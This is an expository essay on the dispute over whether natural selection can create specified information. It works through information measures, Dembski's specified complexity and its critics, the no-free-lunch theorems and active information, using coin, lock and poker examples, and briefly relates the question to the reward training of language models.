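# Can selection over random variation create specified information, and can the training of AI systems be measured in the same bits?

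## What do "information", "specified" and "selection" mean in this dispute?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty and its reduction in bits. Natural selection is the process by which heritable features that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. The dispute is about whether random variation and selection can produce an improbable arrangement that fits an independent pattern, such as a protein that does a particular job, or can only pass on information that already existed elsewhere. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski has long argued that they can only pass it on, and he uses this as an argument against Darwinian evolution. His critics, many of them biologists and computer scientists, reply that selection adds information to genomes all the time and that one can calculate how fast.

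The question also applies to machine learning because developers train AI systems in a similar way. A model produces varied answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the news site Mind Matters (2025), Dembski's principle holds that any system that solves a complex problem must contain the information the solution requires or have access to it. If that restricts evolution, it also restricts trained models, and a method for counting the bits that selection delivers should also apply to training, at least in outline.

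Much of the disagreement arises because several different quantities are called "information". Twenty coin tosses are enough to show how they differ.

### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

Every sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The *surprisal* of an event of probability p is −log2 p bits, so each sequence has a surprisal of −log2(2^−20) = 20 bits, whether it is all heads or a jumble. *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) stresses that Shannon's measure depends on the source that emits the message, not on the message's content. The logarithm is used so that uncertainties add. Two systems with N1 and N2 possible states have N1 × N2 joint states, as Adami points out in *What is Information?* (2016), and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each toss therefore contributes one bit.

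The figure of 20 bits depends on what the observer records. In Adami's example, an observer records heads or tails and also which of four compass quadrants the coin's face points to. This makes eight possible states, or three bits per toss, so the same 20 tosses yield 60 bits. The figure also depends on a *baseline distribution*, the probabilities that outcomes would have without the selection or optimisation under study. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, 20 heads in a row has a surprisal of only 20 × −log2 0.9 ≈ 3 bits. Calling an arrangement improbable assumes a baseline, and the right baseline is much harder to state for a protein or a trained network than for a coin.

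*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a source's outcomes. For 20 flips of the fair coin it is 20 × 1 = 20 bits, since each flip carries what *Prediction in Projection* (2018) calls "one bit of surprise". For the 90% coin it is 20 × (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 9.4 bits. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) prefer a practical interpretation of entropy to the more abstract ones, namely that the best possible code for a source's outcomes has an average length within one bit of the entropy.

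*KL divergence* compares two distributions. It is the average log ratio between the probabilities they give to outcomes drawn from the first. For 20 tosses, the divergence of the 90% coin from the fair coin is 20 × (0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5)) ≈ 10.6 bits. This is the average number of extra bits needed to record the biased tosses in a code designed for fair ones. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

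### Matching a key

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin 20 times yesterday, wrote down the result (the key) and sealed it in an envelope. If today's 20 tosses match the key, their surprisal is 20 bits, the same as for any other sequence. But they also fit a *specification*, a pattern stated independently of the outcome. The independence matters because anyone can produce a match by writing the key after the tosses. Dembski's specified complexity measures how improbable it is, under a chance hypothesis, to match a simply described pattern.

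*Mutual information* is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. For the sequence and the key, it equals the entropy of the sequence minus the entropy that remains once you know the key. Fresh tosses give 20 − 20 = 0 bits. An exact copy gives 20 − 0 = 20 bits. A careless copy, with a 10% chance of error at each toss, gives 20 − 9.4 = 10.6 bits. This equals the KL divergence above because mutual information is itself a KL divergence. Grünwald and Vitányi show that it is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

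Adami complains that writers, Shannon included, have used "entropy" and "information" as synonyms. He says entropy is only potential information, while actual information is whatever lets its holder predict something better than chance. Someone with the careless copy can call each toss in the envelope correctly 90% of the time, while someone with a page of fresh tosses, which has just as much entropy, can do so only 50% of the time. A random source therefore produces 20 bits of entropy on every run but, on average, no information about the key.

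This limit holds only on average, so about once in a million runs a fresh sequence will match the key completely. Grünwald and Vitányi show more generally that the probability that a randomised process raises the information in one string about another by d bits shrinks in proportion to 2^−d. Nobody in the dispute claims that chance alone will write a long message that fits an independent pattern. The parties disagree about whether selection changes the odds.

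Another measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, needs no probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million heads has a very short program, since the count takes about log2(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits and the instruction to print heads takes a small fixed number more. A million fair tosses almost always need a program about as long as the string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For example, there are at most 2^10 programs of ten bits or fewer, so at most 2^10/2^20, or one in 1,024, of all 20-toss sequences can have one. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language up to an additive constant, which would be much larger than the 20 bits in a 20-toss string, and no general procedure can compute it.

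Kolmogorov complexity helps to explain why 20 heads in a row look suspicious even without an envelope, because the sequence can be described briefly as "all heads". It does not identify a sequence that matches the key. The key came from coin tosses and almost certainly has no short description, so a matching sequence is exactly as complex as the key, and about as complex as a typical sequence that does not match. A matching sequence has a shorter description only if the program receives the key as an input and can copy it. Biologists have the same difficulty with DNA. According to *Information theory in molecular biology*, the symbols in a single sequence that carry information look no different from those that do not. Telling them apart requires something besides the sequence. Adami, Ofria and Collier argue in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* that information must be about something,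 and that a genome's information is largely about the environment in which the organism lives.

### What a filter adds

With a filter added, a machine compares 1,024 new random sequences with the key and keeps the one with the most matches. An ordinary sequence matches the key at about 10 of the 20 positions. The selected one matches at about 17 and carries about 8.3 bits of mutual information with the key.

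| How the sequence arises | Average matches out of 20 | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with the key (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tosses of a fair coin | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Heads every time | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the key with 10% errors | 18 | 20 | 10.6 |
| Best match among 1,024 fresh sequences | 17 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Worst match among 1,024 fresh sequences | 3 | 20 | 8.3 |

The tosses had no connection with the key, so the 8.3 bits must have come from the machine's choice. Picking one sequence out of 1,024 can convey at most log2 1,024 = 10 bits, and 8.3 bits is within that limit. If someone swaps the envelope for a different one before the machine opens it, the survivor will match the wrong key at 17 places and the right key at 10, and will carry no information about the right key. By the *data processing inequality*, which Grünwald and Vitányi state for both deterministic and randomised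 processing, no operation on a variable can increase its mutual information with something else unless the operation has access to that other thing. A filter can therefore produce information about the key only if it has access to the key.

However, access can be indirect. A combination lock that clicks when a wheel is in the right position reveals its combination without displaying it. A drought contains no list of drought-resistant genomes, but it filters plants by killing some sooner than others. This matters for Dembski's illustration in which monkeys at typewriters produce Shakespeare with the help of a lab technician who paints out the wrong letters. Mind Matters reports him as saying that the technician already knows the target. The data processing inequality supports him to the extent that the corrections must depend on the target text, but it does not require that dependence to come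 from a mind or a written copy of the finished result.

The last row of the table shows that a machine that keeps the *worst* match produces as much mutual information as one that keeps the best, because a sequence that reliably differs from the key reveals the key equally well. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, raise this objection to using standard measures in biology. If every habitat contained the organisms least suited to it, mutual information between organisms and habitats would still be high. They propose a measure that is high only when the fit is good, which is closely related to the "bits of optimisation" that some writers use for goal-directed processes in general.

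Whether the sequence gained information and where that information came from are separate questions, and much of the public argument confuses them. The survivor gained 8.3 bits, which came from the envelope through the filter. Dembski writes that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information", and in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* he announces a monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information". Peck and Waxman begin their paper with the sentence "Natural selection can create information." They mean that selection sets up a correlation that would otherwise be missing, so that you can infer from a cactus that the ground is dry. In the coin example both descriptions are true of the same event, so genomes can gain information even if selection only redistributes it.

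Dembski's case also requires that explaining the source take at least as much information as explaining what came from it. His paper *The Conservation of Information* makes this claim for searches, saying that finding a good search takes at least as much information as the original search did. He compares information to money, which obeys strict accounting. The comparison is only partly apt, because a payment leaves the payer with less money, while the envelope still holds its 20 bits however many sequences come to match it.

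### Selection as a repeated process

Selection in Darwin's full sense is a repeating cycle, so a filter that acts once does not qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a "focused" use of the word, which covers only the sorting of variants, from a "capacious" use, which covers the whole cycle. Richard Lewontin's 1970 statement of the cycle has three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring. In short, selection requires variation, differential retention and copying. Philosophers have found counterexamples to his exact wording. Samir Okasha notes that selection has no lasting effect if the parents who leave the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. In the coin example, this would happen if the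 filter picked a sequence with 17 matches and the copying step then tossed every coin again. Copies only need to resemble the originals, and the errors supply variation for the next round.

The cycle greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose we start with a random sequence that has 10 matches, copy it with one randomly chosen toss turned over, keep whichever of the two matches the key better, and repeat. Reaching a full match takes about 59 copies on average, whereas drawing whole sequences afresh takes about a million draws. The filter gives a yes or no for each copy, which conveys at most one bit, so 59 copies can supply up to 59 bits, more than the 20 that the sequence ends up with. *Information Theory of Genomes* describes evolution in much these terms: mutations are random guesses about the environment, and organisms with correct guesses survive better. Adami (2011) observes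 in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* that when a population adapts, information about its environment becomes fixed in the genome, but a change of environment can destroy that information. A new key in the envelope would likewise make the matched sequence worthless.

The saving depends on the *fitness function*, the rule that gives each variant its expected reproductive success or its score. Counting matches gives credit for partial success. A lock that opens only for the complete key gives none, so the cycle of copying and keeping has no advantage over blind tossing, and either takes about a million tries. Real environments have no single target sequence against which to score organisms. How often they reward partial success is an empirical question that the definitions do not settle, and much of the substantive dispute depends on the answer.

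### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists web crawls, books and articles as examples of such text. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the text under the model. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. In *reward training*, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an update to the parameters makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A standard form of that update is the policy gradient, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), reward training differs from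 fine-tuning in that the model receives feedback on its own answers and not just examples to reproduce.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the scores come mainly from either a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer or a check on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in mathematics a simple function can often do the checking. If that function compares the model's answer with a stored solution, it is literally a filter with an envelope. The *base model*, which is the model before the training step being measured, takes the place of the fair coin. Its answers are far from uniformly random because pretraining has already put a great deal of information about text into its parameters, so any count of the bits that reward adds must start from the base model's own probabilities.

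## Can specified complexity show that selection did not produce something?

Someone watching the machine compare sequences with the sealed key would know that a filter had produced the match. Dembski devised specified complexity for cases where nobody saw the process, such as the origin of the flagellum or the eye. He holds that we can tell from an object's features that no unguided process made it, even if we know nothing about its history. He has given the idea several mathematical forms since 1998.

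### From the explanatory filter to a formula

In *The Design Inference* (1998) Dembski proposed a procedure called the explanatory filter. The investigator first checks whether some natural law made the event likely. If none did, and the event is both very improbable and fits a specification, he rejects chance and attributes the event to design. Dembski's favourite example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who was supposed to draw lots for the top line of the ballot and gave it to the Democrats 40 times out of 41. Any particular sequence of 41 fair draws has a probability of about 1 in 2.2 trillion, so that improbability alone doesn't rule out chance. The relevant event is a result at least as favourable to the Democrats as Caputo's. It includes only 42 sequences, with a combined probability of about 1 in 50 billion.

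Dembski (2012), in *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, concedes that the 1998 book used the word "design" both for specified complexity and for the action of an intelligent agent, and that the first does not strictly entail the second.

*No Free Lunch* (2002) applied the method to biology. Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, quotes its three requirements as "contingency, complexity, and specification". An outcome is contingent if natural laws allow but don't require it, and complex if its probability is below 10^−150. Dembski got this bound by multiplying the number of particles in the observable universe (about 10^80), the maximum number of state changes per second (10^45) and a generous allowance of time (10^25 seconds). He argued that the universe could contain at most 10^150 events, so an event with a probability below 10^−150 had no realistic chance of occurring.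 A probability of 10^−150 is a surprisal of 150 × log2 10 ≈ 498 bits, which is the source of the 500-bit threshold used throughout this literature.

A fixed threshold takes no account of how many patterns an observer might have noticed. Dembski (2005), in *Specification*, therefore replaced it with a formula:

χ = −log2 [10^120 × φ(T) × P(T|H)]

H is the chance hypothesis, which serves as the baseline distribution, and P(T|H) is the probability under H of an outcome that fits the pattern T. The factor φ(T) is the number of patterns that the observer can describe at least as simply as T. Dembski compares it to the number of small targets on a wall, because an archer who hits one is less impressive if targets cover the wall. The factor 10^120 allows for repeated tries, and is the computer scientist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many bit operations the observable universe could have performed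 in its history. If χ is greater than 1, the product in the brackets is below one half, and Dembski rejects H.

For 500 heads in a row, with H as fair tossing, P(T|H) is 2^−500. Only 500 tails is as easy to describe, so φ(T) is 2, which subtracts one bit. The factor 10^120 subtracts another 398.6 bits, leaving χ = 500 − 1 − 398.6 = 100.4 bits, which rules out fair tossing. A hundred heads would score about −300, because the formula allows for coin tosses across the whole universe. For local questions, Dembski replaces 10^120 with the number of tries people could have made. With ten billion tries, which subtract 33.2 bits, a hundred heads scores 65.8 bits.

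### Algorithmic specified complexity

Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, measure simplicity by the length of a program, not by a count of patterns. The score of an object x is

A(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x|C)

The first term is the surprisal of x under the chance hypothesis P. The second is the Kolmogorov complexity K of x when the program is given a context C, such as a dictionary or the laws of physics. An object scores high if it is improbable under P but easy to describe given C. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the length of any program that prints x from C is an upper limit on K and so gives a lower limit on the score, up to the usual additive constant. The second edition of *The Design Inference* (Dembski and Ewert, 2023) also defines specified complexity as surprisal minus description length.

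*Order, Organization, and Randomness* calls the measure "mathematically hybrid", and the blog post *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014) likens the subtraction to mixing apples and oranges. But the same post also proves the main theorem about the measure: if P is the true distribution, the probability of a score of at least k bits is at most 2^−k.

The proof uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If a computer reads fair coin tosses as its input, a given program of length L turns up with probability 2^−L. Since no two programs can begin the same series of tosses, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each object has its own shortest program, so the sum of 2^−K(x|C) over all objects is also at most 1. For each object that scores at least k, the definition rearranges to P(x) ≤ 2^−k × 2^−K(x|C). The total probability of these objects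 is therefore at most 2^−k.

A score of 20 bits should therefore turn up at most about once in a million draws from P. The theorem holds for any process that P describes, including selection. It also answers the complaint that the score compares unlike quantities. If we write Q(x) for 2^−K(x|C), the score is log2 of Q(x)/P(x), which compares the weight P gives an object with the weight that a preference for short descriptions gives it. Mathematicians have built tests of randomness on this kind of comparison since the 1960s. Someone who stakes a dollar and gets back 2^A(x) dollars should expect at best to break even if P is true, so a huge win is good evidence that P is false, though it does not show which process to believe in instead.

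The worked examples in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity* show how much the score depends on P and C. They include the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has 43 characters including spaces. The last score below follows from the chapter's figures, and each score minus the constant is a lower limit.

| Chance hypothesis | Context | Surprisal (bits) | Description length (bits) | Score (bits) |
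|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits, 32 to a character | English alphabet | 1,376 | 215 | 1,161 |
| Random letters and spaces | English alphabet | 204 | 215 | −11 |
| Random letters and spaces | Dictionary of 615,100 word forms | 204 | 179 | 25 |
| Random letters and spaces | Ten-word dictionary that covers the sentence | 204 | 36 | 168 |

The top two rows differ only in the chance hypothesis, and that change removes more than 1,100 bits. Ewert and colleagues add that a model picking random English words would account for all the specification in the sentence.

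They also score a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three. The tosses score about 62 bits against the hypothesis of a fair coin and −20 against the hypothesis of the biased coin. (The chapter gives 343 for the first score, because it computes the entropy with natural logarithms and labels the result as bits.) So a purely random process can get a score that a fair coin would almost never get. Ewert and colleagues acknowledge that the score tests the random model used and "does not exclude the existence of another more accurate model".

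### What a high score rules out

Selection is another model of this kind. Suppose the copying and keeping from the coin example runs for 200 copies, and someone finds the finished sequence and sees that it matches the key at all 20 places. Since the key existed beforehand, φ(T) is 1. If we allow fair tossing 200 tries, the score is 20 − log2 200 ≈ 12.4 bits, and the finder correctly rejects fair tossing. But copying and keeping reaches a full match within 200 copies more than 99.9% of the time, so if H is that process, the score is about zero. The finder would be wrong to conclude from the 12.4 bits that selection had not produced the sequence.

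A passage on the website TalkDesign accepts that selection can make an improbable outcome nearly certain, but argues that the outcome then no longer counts as complex. Its example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that reaches a target phrase by mutation and selection. According to the passage, the program needs about 40 tries, while pure chance would need 10^40. The passage calls such a program a "probability amplifier" and therefore a "complexity attenuator". On this account, selection can never generate specified complexity, but only because anything it produces reliably no longer counts as improbable. This makes the claim true by definition, so it doesn't help anyone find out which biological structures selection produces reliably.

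Critics have long complained that the calculation switches between the two readings of H. If Dembski calculates the improbability under uniform chance and then concludes that selection could not have produced the result, he has rejected a hypothesis he did not test. TalkOrigins' *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, a long critique of the 2002 book, has a chapter on what it calls the uniform-probability method, which treats every arrangement of the parts as equally likely. The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit raise a similar objection in a 2011 paper.

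In their protein example, Ewert and colleagues take H to be the hypothesis that a gene's bases are drawn uniformly at random. Using Douglas Axe's estimate that as few as 1 in 10^77 amino-acid sequences will fold and perform a particular function, they calculate a score of about 256 bits, minus a small term for the length. They acknowledge that Darwinian evolution does not choose bases uniformly and that the calculation tests only "a simplistic chance model". A score of 256 bits would not rule out even uniform chance under the 2005 formula, which allows 399 bits for the number of tries possible in the universe.

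Dembski takes the other reading for the bacterial flagellum, the rotating filament that many bacteria use to swim. He specifies that H includes "Darwinian and other material mechanisms", which is the right hypothesis to test. The 2005 paper describes the flagellum as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". With a vocabulary of 100,000 basic concepts, there are about 10^20 descriptions of four concepts or fewer, so χ exceeds 1 only if P(T|H) is below ½ × 10^−140. But the paper says that the precise calculation of P(T|H) "has yet to be done" and refers to preliminary estimates that point to a very small value.

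The whole argument depends on those estimates. The probability that evolution would produce a flagellum depends on which proteins the ancestors already had, which intermediate forms were useful and for what, how large the populations were and how long they had. In *No Free Lunch* Dembski estimated how likely the parts would be to come together at random, which again tests uniform chance. The formula can convert the probability with selection included to bits, but someone must first find that probability by other means. Anyone who knew that it, P(T|H), was below 10^−140 would hardly need the rest of the formula. The 2023 definition has the same problem, because its first term is still a surprisal under whichever hypothesis the investigator chose.

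The flagellum calculation has another defect. Dembski counts the simplicity of "rotary propeller", which many possible structures would fit, but he defines the event as the evolutionary pathway to the particular flagellum of *E. coli*. The same mistake in poker would be to score a hand using the simplicity of "full house" but the improbability of its five exact cards. Since 3,744 hands are full houses, this would overstate the score by log2 3,744 ≈ 11.9 bits. The overstatement could be far larger for the flagellum, because nobody knows how many other structures would let a bacterium swim by rotating a part.

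Dembski denies that he argues from ignorance. He calls his method an eliminative induction, which refutes competing explanations one by one, as detectives do, and he says the bare possibility of some unknown mechanism is no reason for doubt. He also asks for parity. In the Miller-Urey experiment of the 1950s, sparks in a flask of simple gases readily produced amino acids, and scientists took the high probability as support for a chemical origin of life. Dembski argues that a low probability should likewise count for design. The parity argument is reasonable as far as it goes, and he is right that unknown mechanisms cannot block every inference. But selection is a known mechanism and the leading competitor, so an eliminative induction has to eliminate it, and the calculation needed to do so has not been done.

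Elsberry and Shallit also worry that, because the filter rules out known natural laws first, it tends to attribute structures that people do not yet understand to design by default. For example, when iron cools below about 770 °C, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms line up. If we treat each atom as a coin that can point up or down, a thousand aligned atoms have a surprisal of 1,000 bits and a very short description, so they score well over 500 bits against random orientation. Someone who had never heard of magnetism would have no law to explain the alignment. Ewert and colleagues reply that a short description does not imply a simple natural cause, since a short program may take an astronomical time to run, and waves do not write English on beaches although English is compressible. They are right about English, but the iron shows that a structure with a simple natural cause can also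 score highly, so a high score does not show whether such a cause exists.

### Does rejecting chance require a rival?

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), object to the whole eliminative approach. They argue that making the evidence very improbable is not in itself a reason to reject a hypothesis, because a true hypothesis can do this, as the hypothesis that a coin is fair does for any long sequence of tosses. Hypotheses should instead be judged by whether a rival makes the same evidence more probable. To be compared in this way, a design hypothesis has to say what a designer would be likely to produce.

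Dembski answers, in Metanexus and again in the 2005 paper, that the comparison implicitly depends on specification. The Metanexus article *Another Way to Detect Design?* argues that nobody can compare probabilities for Caputo's exact sequence. It argues that one has to use the composite event "at least 40 Democrats" instead, and that the purpose of a theory of specification is to pick out such an event.

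The calculation does not support this. Suppose a cheat would give the Democrats the top line 98% of the time. The exact sequence, with its single Republican in one particular place, then has a probability of 0.98^40 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0089, compared with 1 in 2.2 trillion under fair drawing. The evidence favours cheating by about 20 billion to one, and the calculation uses no composite event. It does require an assumption about how a cheat behaves, such as the 98%. People can make one for Caputo because they know what party officials want.

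Design theorists have no comparable knowledge of any designer of the flagellum, and Dembski denies that they need it. He notes, taking the point from Sober himself, that archaeologists recognise tools whose purpose they cannot guess. He also argues that if recognising design always required earlier experience of designers, nobody could have recognised the first case. Finally, he imagines aliens proving that they had the technology to build cells and had visited Earth at the right times. The facts of biology would be the same as before, so he argues that if design would be the better explanation then, it should be the better explanation now.

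Even when a tool puzzles archaeologists, however, they know that people lived at the site, that people shape stone and that weather shapes it differently. People can begin to learn about designers by watching themselves and others make things. Evidence that aliens capable of the work were present would also change the case for design, even if the object itself stayed the same. The philosopher Lutz (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* that a theory is testable only if it makes some observation more or less probable, and that intelligent design does not do this until its proponents specify the designer. His chapter is due to appear in a volume that Dembski is co-editing.

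Eliminative tests still have value. The bound of 2^−k holds without any account of designers. Similarly, a casino can conclude that a suspicious die is unfair and stop using it before it knows who loaded it.

### Patterns noticed after the event

People notice most patterns in nature only after they exist, so we may suspect that the pattern was chosen to fit the outcome. Dembski replies that some patterns noticed afterward are still convincing. He gives a string of 100 zeros and ones that passes the usual rough checks for randomness, with about as many zeros as ones and runs of plausible length. Then he divides it into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on, which shows that it lists the binary numbers in order. Nobody who sees this will believe that the string came from coin tosses, even if they noticed the pattern only afterward.

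The factor φ(T) is supposed to separate such cases from contrived ones. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" describes a single poker hand and is four times less probable than "royal flush", which describes four. But its description is longer, and so many patterns have descriptions of that length that it scores lower. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses on the same data. The correction works if the vocabulary was fixed in advance. If "flagellum" were itself a basic concept, φ(T) would fall from 10^20 to 10^5, and the score would rise by 50 bits with no change in the bacterium. But about 465 bits have to come from P(T|H), so for the flagellum the choice of words matters much less than the missing value of P(T|H).

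A context C chosen to fit the outcome can inflate algorithmic specified complexity. The proof of the 2^−k bound assumes that C does not depend on the outcome. If someone tosses a fair coin a thousand times and then puts a copy of the result into C, a short program can reproduce the result by copying it, so the tosses score nearly 1,000 bits. Any other thousand tosses would score as high if their result were put into C. The ten-word dictionary in the table is a milder version, because only someone who had already seen the sentence would compile it. Ewert and colleagues accept that a specially chosen context can give any object a high score. They compare this to Arabic, which looks like scribble to people who cannot read it, and they ask investigators to choose the context independently of the object.

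This is hard to do for living things, and here the two papers conflict. Dembski wrote in 2005 that a short description immediately guarantees independence, which let him drop the separate test for it that the 1998 book had required. The 2014 chapter, which he co-wrote, says that flight and self-replication do not qualify as independent patterns, because people know of them only from observing organisms, and that the same is true of almost any specification in biology. If so, a short description does not guarantee independence. "It flies" is short because people had seen birds and insects fly and had made a word for it.

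## Do the no-free-lunch and conservation theorems rule selection out?

Nobody has calculated the probability that selection would produce a flagellum. Dembski has another argument that would make the calculation unnecessary if it worked. He treats evolution as a search through possible genomes and applies general theorems about searching. If no search can beat blind chance without prior information about its target, then selection can't either, whatever the biological details. In Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, he concludes that "evolutionary processes cannot create the information required to power biological evolution". The critics discussed below mostly accept the theorems, but they deny that the assumptions describe nature.

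### The no-free-lunch theorem on three points

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search a finite set of points for a high score. Such an algorithm picks a point, receives its score, uses the scores so far to pick the next point, and never picks the same point twice. If we average over every possible fitness function (assignment of scores to points), all such algorithms have the same probability of getting any given series of scores.

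Three points in a row, a, b and c, can each score 0 or 1, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible fitness functions. One algorithm always tries a, b and c in that order. Another tries b first, then a if b scored 1 or c if b scored 0, and then the remaining point.

| Scores at a, b, c | Scores met in fixed order | Scores met by the algorithm that starts at b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
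| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both right-hand columns contain each of the eight possible series once, but in a different order. Each algorithm therefore finds a 1 within two tries for six of the eight functions. The fixed order does better when only a scores 1, and the other algorithm does better when only c does.

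The mathematician Häggström (2006) gives a short proof in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Choosing one of the eight functions at random, with equal probabilities, is the same as tossing a separate coin for the score at each point. The scores already seen then carry no information about the next one, so it makes no difference how the algorithm chooses where to look. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

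The deck contains one ace of spades and 51 other cards, so the theorem evidently does not need every conceivable fitness function. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that if every function in a set has equal weight, all algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's scores among the points gives a function that is also in the set. In Häggström's version for unequal weights, every shuffling of the scores must be as probable as the original.

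Suppose the three points a, b and c have the scores 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The six possible orders form a closed set, and every algorithm finds the 3 within two tries in four of them. Now remove the two orders that have the lowest score in the middle (2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2). The four that remain each have a single peak. They no longer form a closed set, because swapping the first two scores of 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 1, 3, which we have removed. Even this little regularity makes one method better than another, since trying a and then its neighbour b finds the 3 in three of the four orders, while trying a and then c finds it in two.

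Closed sets are also rare. The eight functions in the table fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set contains all or none of each group, so only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are. However, rarity alone does not show that closed sets don't occur in nature. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, also warns against thinking that the theorems matter only if all problems are equally likely. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, as many ways of assigning probabilities to problems favour the first as favour the second. A defender of selection therefore has to show that real fitness functions have a regularity that suits selection, and not just that they are not uniformly distributed.

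### Do real fitness functions resemble random ones?

Dembski's *No Free Lunch* is named after the theorem. In Häggström's reconstruction, its argument begins with blind search. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and Häggström accepts that the odds against drawing a complex organism's genome at random are between 10^1,000 and 10^1,000,000,000 to one. By the theorem, no other algorithm can be expected to do better than blind search, so Darwinian evolution can't either, unless its fitness function happens to suit it. In that case, Dembski argues, the specified complexity was already present in the algorithm or the fitness function. He calls this the displacement problem.

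Häggström replies that the uniform average is a modelling assumption like any other. In his experience, such distributions are seldom good models of physical or biological processes, and nobody has proposed a mechanism that would produce fitness functions in this way. He accepts that the argument would still be a challenge if real fitness functions looked like typical draws from the uniform distribution. In a typical draw, however, the fitness of each DNA sequence would be unrelated to that of its neighbours, so changing a single base in a healthy person's genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. Human genomes mutate often enough that nobody would be alive if this were the case.

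This rules out the uniform assumption. Similar genomes have similar fitness far more often than it implies, and Häggström points out that this clustering is largely why searching among neighbours works better than searching blindly. But his evidence comes from genomes close to ones that already function, so it does not show that a path of useful intermediates leads to every structure that organisms have. No theorem about searches in general could settle that.

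Wolpert himself reviewed Dembski's book in *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002). He complains that the book is "written in jello" because it never gives values for the quantities in the theorems, so it claims nothing precise enough to be right or wrong. He also objects that the theorem assumes a fixed fitness function, whereas evolving species alter one another's fitness functions, and that no-free-lunch results fail for such coevolution. Later mathematical work weakened this objection. It found exceptions where coevolving players jointly train a champion for a later contest, but the theorem still holds in the usual biological case, which has no champion. Häggström also notes that Wolpert and Macready had a version for fitness functions that change over time. Clustering is the better reply to Dembski because it applies whether or not the fitness function stays fixed.

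Wolpert connects the theorem with David Hume's question of whether experience can justify learning from experience. Averaged over all conceivable worlds, no method of learning beats guessing. People still learn because the world they live in has regularities, which the average does not take into account.

A forum discussion of *Wolpert's review of NFL* quotes Dembski's answer to critics who thought his book depended on the no-free-lunch theorems. He says that his key point is displacement and that the theorems are only one instance of it. If so, refuting the uniform average does not refute his argument, because he can grant that real fitness functions are favourable and still ask how they came to be so.

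### Active information

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks measure how much a search improves on blind search by comparing their probabilities of success, p for blind search and q for the other search. The difficulty of the problem is −log2 p bits for blind search and −log2 q bits for the other search. The difference, log2(q/p), is the *active information*.

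Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of including the right combination, which makes the problem 13.6 bits hard. For someone who knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations are possible, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits, or one for each wheel. False information makes it negative, since someone who wrongly believes that all the digits are odd would do better to guess blindly.

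Active information can come from extra tries as well as from knowledge. Dembski and Marks show that when success is unlikely, making Q blind tries instead of one adds about log2 Q bits. In the coin example, the 200 rounds of copying and keeping have about 20 bits of active information compared with one blind draw. But 200 blind draws would have 7.6 of those bits, so only the 12.4 bits calculated earlier come from credit for partial matches. How much active information evolution needs therefore depends on how many tries the blind search gets.

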